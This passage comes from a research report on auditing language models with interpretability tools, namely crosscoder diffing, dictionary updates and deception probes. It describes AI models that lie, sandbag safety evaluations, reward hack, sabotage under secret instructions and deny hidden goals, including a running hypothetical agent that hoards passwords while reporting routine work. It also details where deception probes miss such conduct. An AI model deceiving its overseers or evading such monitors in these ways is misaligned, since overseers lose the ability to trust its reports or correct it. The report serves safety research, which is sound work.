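The main saving is in the time spent reading and labeling features. At a minute each, one person would need about 154 working days to label all 73,728 features in the Gemma crosscoder, but just over two hours to label the 134 new ones. Minder and colleagues estimate that recording the activations and training one crosscoder takes about 26 processor-hours, which is less than $100 at $3 an hour. That covers a single layer of a 2-billion-parameter model, and they estimate that an 8-billion-parameter model would cost two and a half to three times as much.

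The BatchTopK crosscoder found no new features in either of the last two updates, which are more like a company's successive releases than the step from base to chat is. Training may have changed only which inputs activate existing features, as in feature drift, or the crosscoder may have missed a small change.

Even for the larger step from base to chat, the crosscoder captured only part of the difference. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, replaced the part the crosscoder could reconstruct with the chat model's version, and ran the remaining layers of the chat model. This reduced the gap between the resulting predictions and the chat model's own by 59%. Replacing only the part the crosscoder couldn't reconstruct reduced the gap slightly more. An auditor who read every new feature could therefore still miss much of what had changed.

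### Finding small changes

A crosscoder can easily miss a narrow change because training rewards it for reconstructing common activity. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, added a term that rewards it for predicting the difference between the versions:

L_Δ = ‖(h′ − h) − Σ f_j (d′_j − d_j)‖²

The sum excludes the one-fifth of the features reserved for what the versions share, so those features can't account for the difference. The researchers also had both versions answer a range of ordinary prompts, then ran all the answers through both versions. This makes the effects of fine-tuning easier to see, even if nobody knows which prompts would reveal them.

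They tested the method on ten models with planted behaviours, including false beliefs and a habit of hinting at a particular word without revealing it. For each model they examined only the three features that looked most specific to the fine-tuned version. They found features that controlled the planted behaviour in all the settings they tested, and the method did better than earlier crosscoders. Training used about 200 million tokens, a fortieth of what Google DeepMind used for each of its wide Gemma Scope dictionaries.

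This is encouraging for finding something like the password habit, but the test was easier than an audit. Kassem and colleagues knew what each model had learned, so they could recognise the right feature. The method also did no better than a simpler one that examines the difference in activations without a dictionary, although the simpler method needs an AI agent to question the model. Auditors could run both methods on each new version, since they would have few features to read.

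### Comparing different base models

When a company replaces its base model, the old dictionary no longer applies, but a crosscoder can still compare the two models because a feature's vectors in each, d_j and d′_j, may have different numbers of dimensions. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's open GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned. They matched passages of text across the models because each model splits text into tokens differently. They also reserved some features for each model alone by fixing the other model's vectors for those features at zero.

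As the researchers expected from earlier work, the Qwen models had features that controlled how closely their answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The researchers also found an unexpected feature in GPT-OSS-20B that controlled refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

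Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. Reserving 5% of 131,072 features gives about 6,500, so language models would have to sort them before people read any. The results also varied with the random starting point, and in one set of three training runs, a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two. If such a feature has an independent two-thirds chance of appearing in each run, it would appear in at least one of three runs 96% of the time.

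Auditors could use the shared features to draft labels for a new base model from the old ones, then check the drafts against the new model's own text. Jiralerspong and Bricken took a direction that made Llama flatter its users, found the shared features whose Llama vectors were closest to it, and averaged those features' Qwen vectors. Adding the average to Qwen's activations made Qwen flatter its users too. The method is less suitable for two versions of the same base model, where the researchers had trouble isolating features in early experiments.

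Anthropic used model diffing in an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to follow how the model's awareness of being tested emerged during training, according to the company's 2025 report, which Jiralerspong and Bricken cite. They don't say what the audit cost. They suggest that diffing might have caught the excessive flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 GPT-4o update before release, but nobody had tried it on that update.

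### Updating a dictionary

A diff shows auditors where to look, but they still need a dictionary that works well on the new version. They can get one by training the old dictionary further, as Google DeepMind did for the Gemma 3 chat models. As a rough guide to how few tokens this might take, Galichin and colleagues trained their base dictionaries on 2 billion tokens and separate chat dictionaries, from scratch, on 0.5 billion. The chat dictionaries still reconstructed the chat models' activations better than the base dictionaries did.

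An update that starts from the old dictionary should therefore need no more than about 0.5 billion tokens to match those results. That would save the company at least three quarters of the computation for recording activations and for training.

Starting from the old dictionary may also save most of the labels. Duan cites work by Paulo and Belrose showing that dictionaries trained on the same data learn substantially different features when their random starting values differ. A company that trains from scratch would therefore lose its labels even if the model had barely changed. If it updates the old dictionary instead, feature 5,000 in the new version is likely to be similar to feature 5,000 in the old one, so engineers can compare the two and relabel only the features that have changed.

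Monitoring teams should compare each new version with the version whose features people originally labeled, because small changes add up. If a feature's correlation from one version to the next is always 0.95 and the changes are independent, the feature passes a 0.9 threshold at every update, but its correlation with the original falls to about 0.81 after four updates.

### Whether circuits persist

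At least one traced mechanism has carried over to a later version of a model. Tsatsos describes a 2024 study in which Prakash and colleagues examined how a model tracks which thing has which property. After fine-tuning, the same components did this job more strongly.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found similar stability in where models look up facts. They gave a model a false statement, such as that Seattle is in France, and replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding one from a true statement about Paris. If the answer moved from "false" to "true", that layer and token mattered for the fact. Maps of which layers and tokens mattered in Llama 3.1 8B before and after fine-tuning correlated at about 0.98 or higher on every dataset, partly because most places scored zero in both versions. At a few places, the importance changed by up to half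 the full scale.

Activations from the base model nearly always worked when researchers inserted them into the fine-tuned model, but activations from the fine-tuned model often failed in the base model. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones. An explanation of the base model could therefore remain correct for the fine-tuned model but be incomplete.

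Refusal is less stable. Du and colleagues found that the direction for refusal differed between the base and fine-tuned models, and that the base model's direction had limited effect on the fine-tuned one. The direction for true statements stayed similar and still worked on the fine-tuned model. Tsatsos also cites a 2026 study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which the way a model computed refusals depended on the training method. Fine-tuning seems to preserve general abilities from pretraining better than the behaviour it is meant to change, which is the behaviour auditors care about most. A habit of hiding passwords that arises in reinforcement learning would probably also be less stable, although none of these studies tested it.

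Neither Du and colleagues nor Prakash and colleagues used attribution graphs. An auditor could check an old graph by repeating its interventions on the new version, such as suppressing the "Texas" features to see whether the model still answers "Austin". This takes little computation if the features still work. But a new version could pass every such test and still have a behavior that no old graph covers, so the auditor would also need a diff.

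### Retraining at every version or at every new base

By the earlier estimates for a model the size of Gemma 2 9B, a full study would take about 4,900 processor-hours to train the dictionaries and the cross-layer transcoder, plus 1,200 hours for people to explain a hundred prompts. Suppose the company builds four versions on one base model, and each update needs a quarter of the original computation plus about 80 processor-hours for a crosscoder at one layer. If a fifth of the old explanations fail when auditors recheck them, and each takes 12 hours to replace, an update would take about 1,300 processor-hours and 240 hours of people's time.

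| Policy over four versions | Processor-hours | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|
| Full study of every version | 19,600 | 4,800 |
| Full study of the first, updates for the other three | 8,800 | 1,920 |

Updating saves 60% of the reading and 55% of the computation. With 64 processors and ten people, an update takes about four days instead of 24, so the company could check a new flagship model within a week if it kept the same base.

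The total depends heavily on the share of explanations that fail, and the figure of one fifth is only a guess. If half of them failed, each update would take 600 hours of reading and the total would rise to 3,000 hours. Updating would still take less time than starting again, but each update would take about nine days.

The calculation also assumes that auditors who update an old study find new faults as reliably as auditors who start from scratch. A company could test this by running an auditing game on the successor of a model that auditors had already studied. One team would get the old study and a diff between the two models, and another would get enough time for a full study.

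## Whether probes catch deception they were not trained to find

Being able to refit a probe in minutes is of little use if it detects the wrong thing. The main difficulty with deception is finding realistic training examples. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?* that researchers have no examples of highly capable models lying strategically about their goals, so they train deception probes on substitutes, usually models they have told to lie. Probes trained on a narrow set of such lies often miss other kinds or react to the wording. Probes trained on much more varied lies did far better in late 2026, including on falsehoods that testers had not planted.

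### Probes trained on instructed lies

The best-known deception probe comes from a 2025 study by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person and gave it the same unfinished statement each time, such as "The blue whale is the". The probe learned to distinguish the two cases using activations recorded before the statement became true or false, so it had to pick up the effect of the instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the probe's AUC was above 0.96 on tests for behaviors such as concealing insider trading and deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations.

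The original study also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a 1% false-positive rate. Cooney and his co-authors repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. The code used individual token scores pooled from all the harmless conversations, although the probe was meant to score each conversation by its average. With the correct threshold, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers. The correct threshold must be higher than the original, so the original false-positive rate was above 1%.

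Natarajan and colleagues applied the same method to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers. They also trained 23 probes with more specific instructions, such as to bluff, to conceal or to lie under pressure. The table gives AUCs for some of the sets.

| Kind of deception | General probe | Best specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
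| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Repeating a false answer when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Lying because the prompt says to | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The general probe was nearly perfect when the prompt told the model to lie. When the model denied known facts under pressure, the probe tended to score the lies as more honest than the true answers. The last column is an upper bound, because the researchers picked the best probe for each set after seeing the results. When they chose one probe in advance for all ten sets, the average rose only to 0.721.

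Probes trained on examples from the same set they were tested on had an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations did contain the information needed to detect the deception. A developer that knows what kind of deception to look for, and has examples of it, can therefore expect a much better probe.

Probes trained on instructed lies also seem to be poor at recognising particular kinds of spontaneous deception. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B scenarios with a reason to deceive but no instruction to do so. A probe trained on instructed deception separated deceptive from honest answers with an AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous deception. But when a probe trained on instructed deception had to sort answers into honest, invented and incomplete, it recognised only 39% of the spontaneous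 omissions and 16% of the inventions. The password-keeping agent's closing message is an omission. (Luikham tested one model, and another model wrote the scenarios.)

### Probes that respond to wording

A probe can also score well in testing because the harmful examples use different words from the harmless ones. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes for malicious requests on seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The probes were right at least 98% of the time on requests from the same sources as the training data, but they detected between 0% and 43% of the malicious requests in two unfamiliar collections.

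Simple classifiers that counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the familiar data, with accuracies mostly above 95%. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make the malicious requests harmless while keeping their form, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests. After GPT-4o rephrased them, the probes flagged at most 17%, so the probes had been reacting mainly to how people phrase malicious requests.

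These probes read only the last token at the last layer, and their harmless training examples were everyday instructions. A probe could do well on such data by learning little more than vocabulary and phrasing. McKenzie and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing training examples that a word-count classifier could label from a few words, but their probe still reacted to the word "emergency".

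Tsatsos trained probes on prompts where alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests. The probes clearly beat a text classifier on prompts of this kind, but a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful training prompts caught only 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts from another collection.

Deception probes have similar faults. Natarajan and colleagues cite work in which the probes flagged fiction and role-play, perhaps because they had learned to separate factual from creative writing. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) cites evidence that linear probes can confuse lying with negation. A probe with these faults might flag an agent writing a spy novel and miss one that reports "Done: 412 duplicates removed" while planning to use the passwords.

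More varied training data helps probes detect lies in unfamiliar styles. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes trained on lies in many styles had an average AUC of about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen, but the models were still lying on instruction. To check whether a probe depends on wording, engineers can train a text-only classifier on the same examples and test both on data from another source. If the text classifier does as well, the test gives no evidence that the probe detects anything beyond the words.

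### Models trained to deceive

Researchers can train deception into a model instead of relying on an instruction. In 2024, Anthropic researchers studied "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears and then harmfully. They averaged the model's activations on each of two contrasting prompts and subtracted one average from the other. They could use the resulting direction to detect when the trigger was present, as Tsatsos recounts.

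Later work questioned how much can be learned from models artificially trained to deceive. A model trained to say that the sky is green may come to believe it or may say it by reflex, and in either case it isn't lying. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were meant to hide. The survey did not include Anthropic's sleeper agents, but the same doubt applies to them, because a model can respond to a trigger without representing its response as deceptive.

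Cooney and colleagues then trained 13 models that stated a hidden belief in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. One model, for example, used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but claimed not to know the user's gender. The researchers fitted separate detectors for each model. In the table, the "Did you lie?" probe reads the activations as the model answers that question, and the last detector uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector labels correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

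| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed → trained lies | AUC, instructed → trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's method | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

The probes kept some ability to rank lies above honest answers, but thresholds set on ordinary conversations were nearly useless. Goldowsky-Dill's method had a balanced accuracy of 0.52, which means it caught only about 5% of the lies if it flagged 1% of the honest answers in this test. A language model that read the written reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that the reasoning revealed. It would have no written reasoning to read in the case of the password plan.

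Reinforcement learning can have an even stronger effect. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a study of four models by Taufeeque and colleagues, in which deception probes averaged an AUC of 0.376 on unfamiliar tasks after reinforcement learning, although nobody had trained the models to evade the probes. Reinforcement learning has only a small effect on probes for harmful requests, so a deception probe may not last as long as a misuse probe.

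*The Truth Was Never Gone* also points to a cause of probe failure that engineers can fix. When a model is honest, the true answer is also the answer it is about to give, so a probe trained only on honest behaviour can learn to detect either one. If it learns to detect the answer the model is about to give, it will label every lie as true. In the paper's experiments, probes trained only on honest behaviour had an AUC near zero at the final layer. Probes trained on both honest and deceptive behaviour had an AUC of 1.000, even on a model that had learned through reward to answer falsely in every case tested. Developers still need deceptive examples, but these results suggest that they can sometimes get them by instructing a model to lie.

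Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring, provides more realistic examples because models do it without being told to. In a 2026 study that Tsatsos describes, Bergen and colleagues trained probes on synthetic examples and found that they also worked in test environments not included in their training data. *Breaking Bad* (2026) adds that these probes can catch hacks that monitors of written reasoning miss. But the probes were trained on examples of reward hacking, so the study shows that they work in new settings but not that they detect new kinds of misbehaviour.

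### Training on many kinds of falsehood

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether more data would solve the problem. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources and labelled each by whether the model had said something it had reason to know was false. Nearly all the labels depend only on the transcript. If a tool reports that a test failed and the model says the test passed, the statement is false whichever model made it. Engineers can therefore reuse those labels for each new model version.

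Most of the transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a yes-or-no reply. To monitor an agent, the researchers add a similar question after each step, try both "Yes" and "No" as the reply, and compare the probe's scores. This takes more computation than an ordinary probe because the model has to process the extra text, about 6% more if the question and replies take 30 tokens and a step takes 500.

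The test used agents that had both an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something harmful. The best probes had AUCs of 0.987 on SHADE-Arena and 0.980 on BashArena, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the best language models that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning. The difference was larger at a 1% false-positive rate. On the largest Qwen model, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the sabotage began than Kimi K3, a large open model, did as a monitor.

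Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving with more training data when the researchers reached the full training set. They set each threshold on the same harmless steps they used for testing, which probably makes all the detectors look slightly better than they are. They also warn that false positives may be a problem in real use.

The researchers also tested the probes on falsehoods that no monitor can recognise from the transcript alone. Chinese models often repeat the Chinese government's position on politically sensitive questions, even where it is false, and no tester had planted this behaviour. On every model but the smallest, the probes separated false from truthful answers with an AUC of at least 0.98. The test was easier than monitoring real conversations because it left out answers that the judge model found only partly false.

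Another test used eight models with hidden goals, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues' study. Each model falsely denied having its own goal and truthfully denied having other goals. The probes' AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models. The median for all eight was 0.908, well above the 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' probes. The newer study's probes had far more varied training data and read six layers instead of one, either of which could explain the improvement.

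Asking each model whether it had been truthful worked about as well as probes in this test. A score based on how strongly the model leaned towards admitting or denying a lie had a median AUC of 0.913. Probes had a clearer advantage with the sabotaging agents.

A probe can also miss a goal that the model doesn't associate with the current situation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company. When business customers asked about this goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials, but it flagged only 2% when users on the free plan asked. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal with free users. Auditors who questioned the model only as free users would probably miss the goal.

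Another gap is that the researchers ask whether an agent has done anything wrong, and the password-keeping agent can truthfully answer no until it uses a password. Engineers would have to ask about its plans, which is closer to the hidden-goal test than to the sabotage tests.

Refitting such a probe doesn't have to delay a release. If the transcripts average 1,000 tokens, running 153,000 of them through a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 15 hours on one H100, or two hours on eight. Fitting the larger probes would add some time.

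### What dictionary features add

If plain probes can do this well, a developer has to decide whether a dictionary is worth its much higher fixed cost. Reading one dictionary feature is almost the same as running a linear probe. Before the ReLU, the value of feature j is

E_j·h + c_j

where E_j is row j of the encoder matrix. This is the probe formula w·h + b, with weights learned from unlabelled text. A server can compute that one feature without the rest of the dictionary, so it costs no more to run than any other linear probe.

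A dictionary can't add information about the activation, because it computes every feature from h. It can lose some. A probe's score splits into two parts:

w·h = w·ĥ + w·(h − ĥ)

A linear classifier on the dictionary's features can exactly reproduce w·ĥ, the part of the probe's score that comes from the reconstructed activation, but not the part that comes from the reconstruction error. If the signs of deception lie mostly in that error, a plain probe can detect them but a classifier on the features can't.

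The GateWatch experiments are consistent with this: short rules built from a few dictionary features were somewhat less accurate than the best ordinary probes, though a classifier that used more features might have closed the gap. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes such a classifier, trained on dictionary features from two fine-tuned versions of a model, one trained on harmless examples and one on reward hacking. The researchers then applied it to versions trained on mixtures of the two kinds of data. Even if this monitor works well, engineers would need to compare it with a plain probe trained on the same versions before paying for a dictionary.

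Features might have an advantage when there are very few examples, since a probe with thousands of weights can easily fit five transcripts by accident. But choosing the best of many features can also produce accidental matches. With n deceptive and n honest transcripts, a feature unrelated to deception has one chance in C(2n, n), the number of ways to choose n items from 2n, of scoring every deceptive transcript above every honest one. A dictionary of 131,072 features would therefore give about 520 accidental matches when n is 5, and fewer than one when n is 10. The real numbers would be lower because most features are inactive on any given text. Auditors still need to check what a feature responds to, or suppress it and observe the effect, before they trust it.

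The better argument for dictionaries is that they can show auditors what to look for. Nobody would have trained a probe for planned rhymes before Lindsey and colleagues found those features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, or for copyright refusals before a crosscoder revealed them in GPT-OSS-20B. Google DeepMind's decision to give fundamental work on dictionaries lower priority is reasonable if the aim is to detect known faults, but harder to justify for finding unknown ones unless another method can find them more cheaply.

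### Turning an audit finding into a probe

Suppose auditors find a feature that is active when the agent decides to keep a password. Engineers can immediately run that feature as a provisional probe over stored transcripts. People then read the highest-scoring transcripts and label those where the agent actually kept a password. They also need transcripts in which an agent came across passwords and ignored or reported them. Otherwise, the probe may learn only to recognise passwords.

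With enough examples of both kinds, engineers can fit a new probe. A simple choice is the difference of means,

w = μ₁ − μ₀

where μ₁ is the average activation on the transcripts with the fault and μ₀ is the average on those without it. They then set the threshold on separate harmless cases. The finished probe doesn't need the dictionary, so engineers can refit it for later versions even if the old features no longer apply.

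Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* describes a similar case. A late stage of training had made OLMo 2 7B more willing to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit. Nobody had planted the fault. The researchers collected 150 requests that the model refused before this stage and answered after it. They ran both responses to each request through the model from before this stage and averaged the differences in activations to get one direction. Adding this direction to that model's activations made it comply with harmful requests, but only when they included a formatting instruction, which suggests the direction was fairly specific to the fault.

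Goodfire used the direction to find the cause of the fault, not to monitor responses. It ranked 378,000 training examples by how closely they matched the direction. Removing the top 30,000 and repeating that stage of training reduced the fault by 63%. The ranking took about 12 H100-hours, or $30, compared with $500 for having a language model judge the examples.

Finding suitable requests probably cost much more. The researchers started with 8,000 requests. For each request, they generated 100 responses with the formatting instruction and 100 without it from each of the two versions of the model, which gave a language model 3.2 million responses to score. At the price per response implied by the $500 figure, scoring them would cost about $2,100.

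Goodfire also tried to find faults without knowing what to look for by grouping prompts and training examples that had similar effects on the activations. The groups showed that the model had become more likely to comply with harmful requests, but Goodfire doesn't claim that it would have identified the role of formatting instructions with this method alone.

The same kind of direction can also help correct a model while it is running. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) describes a system that changes activations only when their score along a reward-hacking direction passes a threshold. Directions taken from coding tasks also reduced reward hacking in ordinary language tasks. Luikham's results suggest that engineers should choose directions for detection and correction separately. Activations from the answer were best for detecting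 deception, while those from the last token of the prompt were best for changing it.

For a fault like the password habit, ten people could label 300 transcripts in about five hours, and fitting the probe would take minutes. The audit that finds the fault would therefore take up nearly all the turnaround time.
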